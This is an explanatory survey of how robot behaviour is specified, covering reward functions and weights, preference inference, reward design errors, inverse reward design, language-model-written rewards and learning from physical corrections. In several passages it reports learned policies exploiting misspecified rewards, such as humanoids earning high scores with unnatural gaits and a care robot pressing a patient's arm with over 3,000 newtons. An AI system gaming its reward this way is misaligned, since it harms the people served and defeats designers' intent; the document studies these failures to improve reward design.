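# Specifying Robot Behaviour During Operation and in Advance

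## What it means to specify a robot's behaviour

Specifying a robot's behaviour means deciding what the robot should do and how, and putting that decision into a form its software can act on. Under *design in advance*, engineers fix the robot's goals or rules before deployment, and the people who later live or work with it cannot change them. Alternatively, those people can specify behaviour while the robot operates, by pushing its arm, speaking or typing to it, taking over the controls, approving or disapproving of what it did, changing a setting or rewriting a rule. From here on, a *correction* means any input a person gives, during a task or after watching one, to change how the robot does it. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, use the word more narrowly, for feedback on a specific error, and list it with demonstrations, evaluations and rankings as one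 of the main signals people use to teach robots.

A household robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a counter to a desk by the shortest path, which passes over an open laptop. The owner dislikes this because the coffee could spill on the laptop, but the owner asked only for coffee, and the arm is working as programmed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from MIT and New York University, opens with nearly the same scene and traces the problem to the request. People who ask for coffee rarely list the properties of the route that matter to them, so the robot has to infer them.

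### Policies, rewards, features and weights

The arm's motion comes from a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot senses to its next action. Here the input might be the positions of the arm, the cup and the objects on the desk, and the output might be a small movement of the joints. Running the policy as the arm moves from the counter to the desk produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states and actions, which roboticists write as τ (tau).

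A policy settles what the robot does without recording what the motion is for. That is the job of the *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour. Some robots plan each motion to get the highest score; for others, engineers train a policy in advance to score well. Nobody can write down a separate score for every possible path, so designers usually build the formula out of *features*. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour that the formula can count, such as distance from a laptop. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much it matters. In the simplest common form, the reward is a weighted sum:

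R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

Φ(τ) (capital phi) lists each feature's total over every moment of the trajectory, and θ (theta) lists the weights. The dot stands for multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. The sum is R(τ), the trajectory's single score.

Suppose the arm's software counts the time steps a trip takes and the steps the cup spends above the laptop. The direct path takes 10 steps, 3 of them above the laptop. A detour takes 14 steps and never crosses it. With a weight of −1 on time and 0 on the laptop, the direct path scores −10 and the detour −14, so the arm takes the direct path. If the laptop's weight is −2 instead, the direct path scores −16 and the detour still scores −14, so the arm takes the detour. Any laptop weight below about −1.33 has the same effect. Doubling both weights doesn't change the arm's choice, because only their ratio matters for planning.

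In these terms, the owner's complaint is that the robot has the wrong θ. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the right θ as a hidden quantity that only the person knows. It differs between people, and one person's θ can change between tasks and even from day to day. A more basic problem arises when the software lacks a relevant feature. If it never counts steps above the laptop, it has no laptop weight to adjust, and the robot will take the direct path as long as the software favours shorter trips. Much of the research on learning rewards avoids this case by assuming that someone chose the relevant features before deployment.

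### Inferring weights from what people do

Owners express what they want through actions, such as guiding the arm round the desk, grabbing it or shouting, rather than by listing weights. To infer θ from this behaviour, the robot's software needs a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, and it cannot learn that model from watching alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. For any observed behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An owner who steers a cup round a laptop may want the laptop dry and be reasonably competent, or may want it soaked and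 reliably pick the worst action for that purpose. More observation does not help, since both explanations predict the same movements.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse story can't be ruled out as contrived either, if "contrived" means long to write down as a computer program. Flipping the sign of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Some absurd accounts are even shorter than the sensible one, such as the account that the owner wants nothing and just happens to move this way. So an assumption about how people choose has to come from outside the data.

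The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, also called Boltzmann-rational. They tend to do what scores well by their own weights, and they sometimes slip:

p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(τ))

The left side is the probability that a person with weights θ produces trajectory τ. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each trajectory's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all possible trajectories so that the probabilities add up to one. A somewhat better trajectory is much more likely because the exponential rises steeply, but a bad trajectory is never impossible.

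Suppose an owner guides the arm by hand and only the two paths above are available. If the owner's laptop weight is −2, the formula gives the detour a probability of 88%. If the weight is 0, the probability is about 2%, since the detour would only waste time. Suppose also that the software starts with even odds between these two hypotheses. After one detour, Bayes' rule (multiply the prior odds by how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence) raises the probability that the owner minds about the laptop to 98%. If the same owner is distracted on the next trip and takes the cup straight over, the estimate falls to about 86%. If the software had assumed perfect rationality, the two trips together would have ruled out both hypotheses.

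Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the formula to many other things people do around robots. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, and they map every option to robot trajectories so that the reward function can score it. For example, an owner who sees the cup nearing the laptop can do nothing, which maps to the trajectory the robot was about to execute, or hit the off switch, which maps to the motion so far followed by standing still. If the owner hits the switch, the robot can learn from that choice between the two trajectories. A spoken "not over the laptop" maps to the set of trajectories that fit the words, and its score is their average reward. A push on the arm maps to a bent version of the planned trajectory.

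Their version also multiplies the reward by a number β (beta), which sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0, people choose at random and their behaviour carries no information. As β grows without limit, every choice becomes a hard constraint that whatever the person picked must score at least as well as the alternatives. The arithmetic above used β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same single detour would have moved the estimate only from 50% to 58%. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential curve from a person who settles for a "good enough" choice, one whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. Of all the probability distributions that meet this condition on average reward, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it builds in the least extra structure.

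The noisy-rationality model has two weaknesses. First, the set of options is often implicit, so an engineer has to guess it, and a bad guess distorts the inference. If the owner could only reach the arm from the left, a push to the right may reflect where the chair stood as much as any preference. Second, people's mistakes are not all random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when someone repeatedly errs in the same direction, the errors do not cancel, and assuming noisy rationality distorts the inference. If an owner always misjudged the height of the cup, the robot would learn the misjudgement as a preference.

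### Vision-language-action models

The policy of many newer robots is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions without consulting a written reward function. Engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that Google sent RT-2 a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, and RT-2 returned a short string of numbers for the gripper's target position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera supplied a new image, and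 the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times per task. RT-2's robot training data came from workers who had steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and those built for handling objects usually output several future actions at once. A current example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). A VLA has no labelled entry for "distance from laptop" that an owner could look up and change. If it runs as a *frozen policy*, meaning its parameters stay as they were at deployment, people can influence it only through its inputs, chiefly the instruction, or by overriding its actions.

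### Three questions to ask of any method

Editing a rule and pushing a robot's elbow have little in common technically, but the same questions apply to both: who specifies the behaviour, what changes inside the robot, and how long the change lasts.

Both designers and users can specify a robot's behaviour. Designers work before deployment, and they include people who choose training data as well as those who write reward functions. Users are the people around the robot while it runs. Baraka and colleagues assume that users know something about the task but not necessarily anything about robotics, machine learning or even teaching. Many systems divide the work between the two, for example by having the designer choose the features and the user set the weights. Even then, the designer has decided which parts of the behaviour the user can influence.

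Specifying a robot's behaviour can change anything from a single action to the whole policy. If the owner holds the arm away from the laptop, that motion changes but the plan behind it stays the same. A setting changes a value the designer has exposed, such as a top speed or a minimum height for the cup. A rule forbids or requires something outright, such as forbidding the robot to carry liquids over electronics, and engineers sometimes write it as a logical formula. A correction can also alter the weights, for example by changing the laptop's from 0 to −2, or the features, so that the software starts taking the laptop into account. Retraining can alter the whole policy. How widely a change applies depends on which of these it alters. If the owner moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a robot with a new weight will still keep the cup clear of it, but one that stored a sideways movement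 may now carry the cup over it.

The same remark from a user can change different parts of a robot's learning system. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) sorts systems that learn by trial and error according to the component that human feedback alters. If a user says "Not there" about part of a desk, the remark might subtract points from the reward, act directly on the policy as advice about which action to take, or steer the robot's experiments away from that area. In a few systems, it would adjust the value function, the running estimate of how much future reward to expect from each situation.

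A change to a robot's behaviour may last for one motion, one task or all later tasks. Losey and colleagues explain that, conventionally, a robot arm gives way while a person is pushing it and returns to its planned trajectory when they let go. Their own method treats the push as evidence about the weights and applies the updated weights to the rest of the current task. Other systems they review improve the trajectory only the next time the robot does the task. What changed does not determine how long the change lasts, since software can discard a new weight when the task ends or keep it for years.

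### The laptop, in advance and during the task

A designer has to specify how the arm should act around the laptop months in advance, without seeing the laptop or knowing the desk or the owner. The designer has to think of electronics in the first place, add a feature that counts the steps a full cup spends above them, and choose a weight that balances it against speed, spills and collisions. (A designer could also skip the weighing and prohibit carrying a full cup over electronics.) Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe this as a loop in which designers evaluate and adjust the reward function until they find it acceptable, and any errors they miss ship with the robot. The specification then applies to all later tasks in every home with the arm, including homes where the laptop is broken and the owner would like the coffee sooner.

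The user notices the problem when the arm is already carrying the cup towards the laptop. The user knows the desk and what matters today, but has perhaps a second or two to react and has never heard of θ. A push might move the arm aside for a moment, or it might shift the weight the software gives the laptop from 0 towards −2, so that the arm goes round the edge of the desk for the rest of the trip. Saying "keep the coffee away from my laptop" could do the same, provided the software takes laptops into account or can start to. Whether the arm takes the detour again tomorrow depends on what the software saves after the trip.

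## Designing a reward function before deployment

Reward design is usually a loop in which the designer chooses features, gives each a weight, lets the software plan or train with the result, watches the robot and adjusts. Suppose the designer of the coffee arm starts with −1 for each time step and −2 for each step the cup spends above a laptop. On the desk described earlier, the arm takes the detour, as the designer intended. In a test office, going round the laptop takes eight extra steps and avoids only two above it, so the arm carries the cup straight over. Changing the laptop weight to −8 corrects this, but in a test kitchen the arm now takes six extra steps to avoid a single step over the laptop's corner, which the designer thinks excessive. The designer has to find by trial and error a weight between −4 and −6, the only range that gives the wanted behaviour in all three rooms.

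Each round takes longer if the robot uses *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward. The designer then has to train a new policy to see how changing a weight affects the robot's behaviour.

### Tuning by trial and error

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and asked authors how they chose their reward functions. The eight teams that described their process had all written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or features by hand until the trained car drove satisfactorily.

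Designing a reward by trial and error overfits it to the conditions of the trials, including the learning algorithm and the length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final policy is learned under conditions they did not tune the reward for. They accept trial and error where watching the robot teaches designers something about what they want, provided the designers change the reward only to match that new understanding.

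Designers can find some faults in a reward function without training a policy on it. Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate both totals, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. This happens when a reward function rewards progress but penalizes collisions too lightly.

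They then asked how much risk each reward function would accept. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking score equally when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, a car that makes 10 km trips could crash every 55 km and still do as well by this reward as a car that never moves. None of the nine published reward functions required driving safer than the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that driver has. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply.)

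One practical argument for lenient collision penalties is that a car crashes constantly early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it that staying parked is the best policy. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can instead start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Neither approach requires changing the reward that defines the task.

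At least 13 of the 19 papers also used *reward shaping*, which means giving points for behaviour that the designers thought would help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Shaping speeds up learning but can conflict with the task. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. One team acknowledged that its cars drove poor lines partly because they always tried to return to the middle of the track.

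In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the suspicion that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. They confirmed it in computational experiments, then found overfitting again when they observed expert practitioners designing rewards under controlled conditions. In the test task, Hungry-Thirsty, an agent on a small grid can eat in one corner and drink in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should go hungry as little as possible. The experts struggled even though they had only four weights to set.

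Booth and colleagues also identified a habit that produces bad rewards whatever the algorithm. Experts typically scored each combination of situation and action separately, by how good it looked, but reinforcement learning maximises the total reward. Suppose the coffee arm's designer gives +1 for every step in which the cup is upright and clear of the laptop, and −2 for every step above it. Both scores look sensible. The direct path earns 7 − 6 = 1 and the detour earns 14, but carrying the cup round the room for a hundred steps without delivering it earns 100.

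### Treating the written reward as evidence

Planning software normally takes the designer's weights as the definition of the task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating them as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Their method applies the noisily rational model to the act of writing a reward:

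P(θ̃ | θ\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β θ\* · Φ̃)

Here θ̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, θ\* is the true list, and M̃ is the environment in which the designer developed the reward. Φ̃ lists the average feature totals that a robot planning with θ̃ would collect in M̃. The formula makes a designer more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour, by the true standard, in the development environment. As before, β sets how reliable the person is. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

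P(θ\* | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ\*) · exp(β θ\* · Φ̃) / Z(θ\*)

P(θ\*) is the probability of those true weights before anyone sees the written reward. Z(θ\*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for each reward, so the researchers approximate it, for instance from a sample.

The main example is a ground robot whose designer set weights for grass and dirt, the terrain they expected. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. No route in the development environment crossed lava, so the lava total in Φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer wrote. The true lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of Z. All lava weights explain the written reward equally well, so the software remains as uncertain about lava as before. It learns much more about grass, which was in the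 development environment.

Suppose the written reward puts no weight on lava, the software gives equal odds to true lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and each step subtracts 1. A six-step route crosses two squares of lava, and a ten-step route crosses none. A robot that takes the written reward literally scores the short route at −6 and the long one at −10, so it drives into the lava. Under the three candidate weights, the short route scores −26, −6 or +14, while the long one always scores −10. The short route averages −6, so a planner that maximises the average also drives into the lava. The uncertainty helps only if the planner is cautious. For example, a planner that picks the route with the best worst case compares −26 with −10 and goes around the lava.

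Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning on simulated maps. The development maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the software had no lava feature and received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

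The researchers generated the written rewards for these tests themselves, so no human designer took part. The method also makes the robot avoid unknown things that would be beneficial. If the unknown squares had held gold worth +10 each, the cautious robot would still have taken the long route. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to resolving such cases. They also note that the method can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include a good approximation of the true one, and they may not include one if the robot's features fail to capture what matters.

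The same mathematics can make the designer's job easier. In the three test rooms above, the hard part was finding one laptop weight that worked everywhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and used software to combine them. The designer might choose −2 for the desk, −8 for the office and −1 for the kitchen. None of these weights works in all three rooms, but each gives the right behaviour in its own room, so it is evidence about the true weight. Multiplying the three probabilities favours weights between −4 and −6, the range that accounts for all three choices.

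Ratner and colleagues compared designing a reward for one environment at a time with designing for all of them at once. They tested 30 people on grid maps and 60 on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase and a person's head and torso. The participants, recruited online, set the reward's weights with sliders. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less *regret*, which is how much less true reward the robot's trajectory earns than the best possible one. Participants also rated this approach easier.

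In follow-up studies on the grid maps, the advantage depended on how well the problem could be divided, and was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, the two processes performed about the same, because participants had to weigh all the terrain types against each other each time. The time saving was also not statistically significant with three, seven or nine maps instead of five. In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the desired path and asked for weights that would produce it, but real designers often have to work out the right path too.

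Separate design still leaves the designer to think of the test rooms. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had software propose them. After each reward the designer writes, the software updates its probabilities for the true weights and looks for the environment M with the largest expected gain in information:

gain(M) = H(now) − expected H(after a reward for M)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the laptop weight could be anywhere from −2 to −8, the desk is a poor test because every weight in that range produces the detour. The office is a better test because weights on either side of −4 lead to different routes there.

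Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution used the method to design rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. They produced 36 designs over four rounds, with the next scene chosen by information gain, by a measure of traffic difficulty or at random. He and Dragan counted violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road in scenes held back for testing, and the rewards designed with the information-gain scenes led to the fewest. Some of the information-gain scenes looked easy, but in one, the current reward produced a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, the car narrowly missed a collision without breaking any of the listed rules, so a count of violations would not have caught the problem. The method needs a simulator or a large collection of realistic scenes, and the designer gets no warning if the deployed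 car meets conditions far outside that collection.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of writing and revising reward functions. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, gave a language model a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and asked it for reward functions in Python. The system trained a policy with each one, kept the reward whose policy did best on the task, and showed the model how the value of each part of that reward had changed during training. The model then revised it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Anthropic Fellows Program, University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, October 2026) reports a run of this loop on a task in which a simulated arm presses a button. All eight rewards the model wrote were valid code, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to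 89%.

Many variants followed Eureka, and their authors tested them with different models, tasks and training budgets. The October paper puts 14 methods into one framework and compares six of them under matched training budgets on four sets of simulated robot tasks. A method called REvolve, which keeps a population of candidate rewards instead of only the best one, was strongest on three of the sets. The other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, including many of their own, and only four clearly helped:

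- ranking candidate rewards by how often their policies complete the task
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before showing it to the language model
- letting the model see the last four rounds of the exchange

By adding a few simple choices to an existing method, they produced two new ones that ranked first and second overall.

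A high score did not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each policy had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. On a set of humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 ratings for naturalness were the lowest possible. Nine learned policies for walking or crawling earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Two raters from the research team are a small panel, but the care robot's failure is clear without more raters.

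Most of these systems choose among rewards using a benchmark score that a person wrote. If that score leaves out force on the patient's arm, the language model gets no signal to add it to the reward, and a better search will only find higher-scoring policies with the same fault. Some systems replace the benchmark with another model that scores images of the robot. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that even people's ratings of task completion from video matched the benchmark only weakly on the care and humanoid tasks, where success depends on things like force and speed. A model that scores images would probably have the same difficulty.

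### Checking a reward against people's rankings

Training a policy for every candidate reward is slow, whether a person or a model writes the candidates. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a check that needs no new training. A person who knows the task ranks some example trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by total score, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how far the two rankings agree:

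σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Their worked example uses the payoffs from the driving calculation above: 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing, which is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A designer still has to look at which pairs disagree, because all pairs count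 equally and a disagreement about crashing lowers the coefficient no more than a disagreement about two equally safe routes.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a version of the Hungry-Thirsty task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. They also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficients. However, the conditions favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure.

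*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the total rewards for each clip. Spacecraft trained with the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the second group. The difference was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Because the coefficient did little to shorten the work, the researchers went on to train reward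 functions directly on people's preferences, using a smoothed version of the coefficient as the training target.

### Specifications written by non-experts

Most of these methods are designed for engineers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked whether people without AI expertise can write a reward function, and whether they would do better writing a *goal*, a list of facts that should be true when the robot finishes.

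A reward function can express preferences that a goal cannot. A planner given a goal looks for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches it. If the coffee arm's goal is "the cup is on the desk", the planner will pass the cup directly over the laptop, since a detour would end with the cup in the same place. A reward function can make the detour score higher. It can also reproduce any goal by giving points for reaching it and discounting later rewards so that the robot hurries.

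The main study had 30 participants. Half of them watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and then wrote a specification that would produce each behaviour. They specified goals by selecting facts from a list and rewards by filling in a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds the suitcase. Each person used both formats in all three settings. The other half read a goal or a reward table and picked the matching video from three options.

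Participants got 47% of the reward tables right but only 18% of the goals, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. Participants would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal although the robot put the suitcase down at the end, so no plan could satisfy the whole list. They were describing the procedure, which a reward table can include.

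Two follow-ups narrowed the gap. In the first, new videos showed when facts stopped being true. Five participants wrote 15 specifications in each format and got 11 goals and 10 reward tables right. In the second, 15 participants worked on the suitcase task and scored facts without pairing them with actions. They got 10 out of 15 right in each format. In the reading task, participants picked the correct video for 93% of the goals and 91% of the reward tables.

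Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts specify and interpret the two formats about equally well. For writing, the evidence comes mainly from the two follow-ups, which were too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. The settings were also simple, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events. Still, none of the results support the common assumption that goals are easier to get right.

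Participants found goals easier to use. Writing a reward table took about 1.8 times as long as writing goals, and participants rated its workload at 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for goals. Of those who wrote specifications, 87% found goals easier and 73% found them more intuitive. In the reading task, time and workload did not differ significantly, but 87% still said goals were easier. Participants in the writing task tended to specify too much rather than too little. The researchers had predicted that they would specify too little, which would have been more worrying because an incomplete specification can let a robot do something unexpected.

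Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested goal-based programming on a larger scale in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*. They randomly assigned 409 people to one of four ways of programming a simulated household robot with on-screen blocks, for tasks such as delivering coffee. In the goal-only version, users stated their goals and marked each as high, medium or low priority. The software converted these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and worked out a policy. In a fuller version, users also listed the actions and the facts about the home that the robot should consider. In the other two versions, which didn't use reinforcement learning, users wrote either step-by-step instructions or if-then rules.

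| Interface | Correct programs | Average length in blocks | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 72.4% | 6.2 | 67.9 |
| If-then rules | 67.9% | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goals only | 59.9% | 2.8 | 61.6 |
| Goals, actions and facts | 50.7% | 8.7 | 54.5 |

Step-by-step instructions produced significantly more correct programs than goals. Goals and if-then rules did not differ significantly overall, but goals did better when the robot might have to check several rooms. In about a third of the incorrect goal-only programs, people listed the steps as goals instead of the final result, the same mistake that Rani and colleagues found. In the fuller version, about half of the incorrect programs left out facts or actions that the robot needed. Ayalew and colleagues therefore had more success when the designer fixed what the robot could sense and do, and the user specified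 only the goals.

### What design in advance does well

Engineers can test a fixed reward function before anyone depends on it. The crash comparison by Knox and colleagues takes only arithmetic, and running it before training would reveal a reward that favours crashing over staying parked. Engineers can also run the finished robot through thousands of simulated rooms, including rooms that software proposes because the reward might fail there. If each owner's corrections change the weights after delivery, each home eventually has a robot whose exact weights nobody has tested. This is one reason to fix safety limits in advance, even when other settings remain adjustable.

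Fixed weights also make behaviour easier to repeat. Given the same planner, weights and sensor readings, the arm will plan the same path, apart from any randomness in the planner. An engineer investigating a spill can replay the situation and find which weight caused it. The arm also does not learn from an owner who steers the cup over the laptop by mistake.

The user doesn't have to do anything, either. In the study by Ayalew and colleagues, about two in five goal-only programs were wrong, even though the participants had completed a tutorial and could watch a simulation of the result. Someone who has just come home with an armful of shopping is unlikely to do better. A robot that already has a suitable reward function can serve that person, as well as guests and children who have never learned to instruct it.

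These advantages depend on the designer choosing a reward that suits the people the robot will serve. Knox and colleagues point out that even for driving, the right balance differs between regions and between passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators. They suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes this context as input. Either way, the designer must know in advance which differences matter.

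## Learning from physical pushes

If the owner of the coffee arm shoves it sideways to keep the cup off the laptop, a typical arm gives way and then swings back over the laptop once the owner lets go. The arm is doing what its controller is designed to do. Under *impedance control*, the most common way of handling contact between people and robot arms, the arm behaves as if a spring and a shock absorber tied it to its planned path:

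u = K(q_r − q) + B(v_r − v)

Here u is the force the motors apply, q and v are the arm's actual position and speed, and q_r and v_r are the planned position and speed at that moment. K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the strength of the damping. Suppose the stiffness at the gripper is 200 newtons per metre. A steady push of 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, then holds the cup 10 cm to one side. When the push ends, the spring pulls the cup back. The owner's push doesn't change the weights that produced the planned path, so the path stays the same.

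Engineers have also built arms that respond to a push by resisting it, stopping, slowing down, or going limp so the person can lead. All of these arms resume the old plan afterwards, because their software treats the push as a disturbance. Losey and colleagues instead treat it as evidence about the weights, reasoning that people usually push a robot on purpose. Their method still uses impedance control to handle the contact, and updates the weights at the same time.

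### From a push to new weights

The software first turns the push into a path the person might have preferred. A push acts on the arm at one moment, but someone who moves the cup 10 cm to the left presumably doesn't want it to jump left for an instant and jump back. So the software bends the whole planned trajectory ξ_r (xi) around the push:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h is the person's force, entered at the moment of the push and zero at all other times. The number μ (mu) sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. With the version of A that the researchers used, if a push moves the middle point of a five-point path with fixed ends by 10 cm, the points on either side of it move by 5 cm.

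Next, the software compares the feature totals of the bent path with those of the planned one and shifts the weights in the direction of the difference:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The number α (alpha) is the learning rate. The weight on a feature rises if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and falls if it has less. The software then plans a new path with the new weights, and the arm follows it under impedance control until the next push.

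In the laptop example, the direct path takes 10 steps, 3 of them above the laptop, and the detour takes 14 steps. The weight on time stays at −1 and the laptop's weight starts at 0. The owner's push bends the direct path into one that takes 13 steps, with 1 above the laptop. That is 2 fewer steps above the laptop, so with α = 0.5 the laptop's weight drops to −1. The direct path now scores −13, still better than the detour's −14, so the arm heads for the laptop again. A second push of the same kind lowers the weight to −2 and the direct path's score to −16, and the arm switches to the detour for the rest of the trip.

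The software could adopt the bent path as its new plan without updating the weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation in which a person wanted a cup of coffee kept away from a laptop. Adopting the bent path changed the route only locally, so the simulated person had to keep pushing. When the robot updated the weights instead, it took the preferred route by itself after four corrections. The new weights also apply to the next obstacle on the route if the same feature covers both.

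### Where the rule comes from

The update rule follows from the noisily rational model of people, with some simplifications. Losey and colleagues assume that a person steers towards a trajectory that scores well by the true weights, while preferring not to push harder than necessary:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The last term measures how far the person bent the path, which stands in for effort, and λ (lambda) sets how much people mind effort. Computing the sum over all possible paths that turns this into a probability takes far too long. Laplace's method, a standard shortcut, replaces the sum with a bell curve centred on the robot's current plan. The result is

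P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

This favours weights under which the bent path beats the planned one by a wide margin. On its own, it would favour infinitely large weights, because doubling θ doubles the margin. A prior prevents that by treating weights close to the starting weights θ⁰ as more probable, which subtracts ‖θ − θ⁰‖²/(2α) from the logarithm of the probability. The best estimate is then θ⁰ plus α times the sum of all the feature differences so far, which is the same as applying the update rule after each push. A larger α therefore also means that the designer trusts the starting weights less.

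Getting this to run while someone is holding the arm took further approximations. In its full form, the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden from the decision-maker. Here the hidden part is θ, and the person's pushes are the clues. (A more general version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also works out how the person should act.) Solving a POMDP with continuous positions and forces can take longer than the whole task. Losey and colleagues therefore made three changes:

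- The software plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next moment, which separates planning from learning. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants, and its plans never count on the person's help.
- It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible θ.
- It plans one path from start to goal, instead of a policy covering every position the arm might reach.

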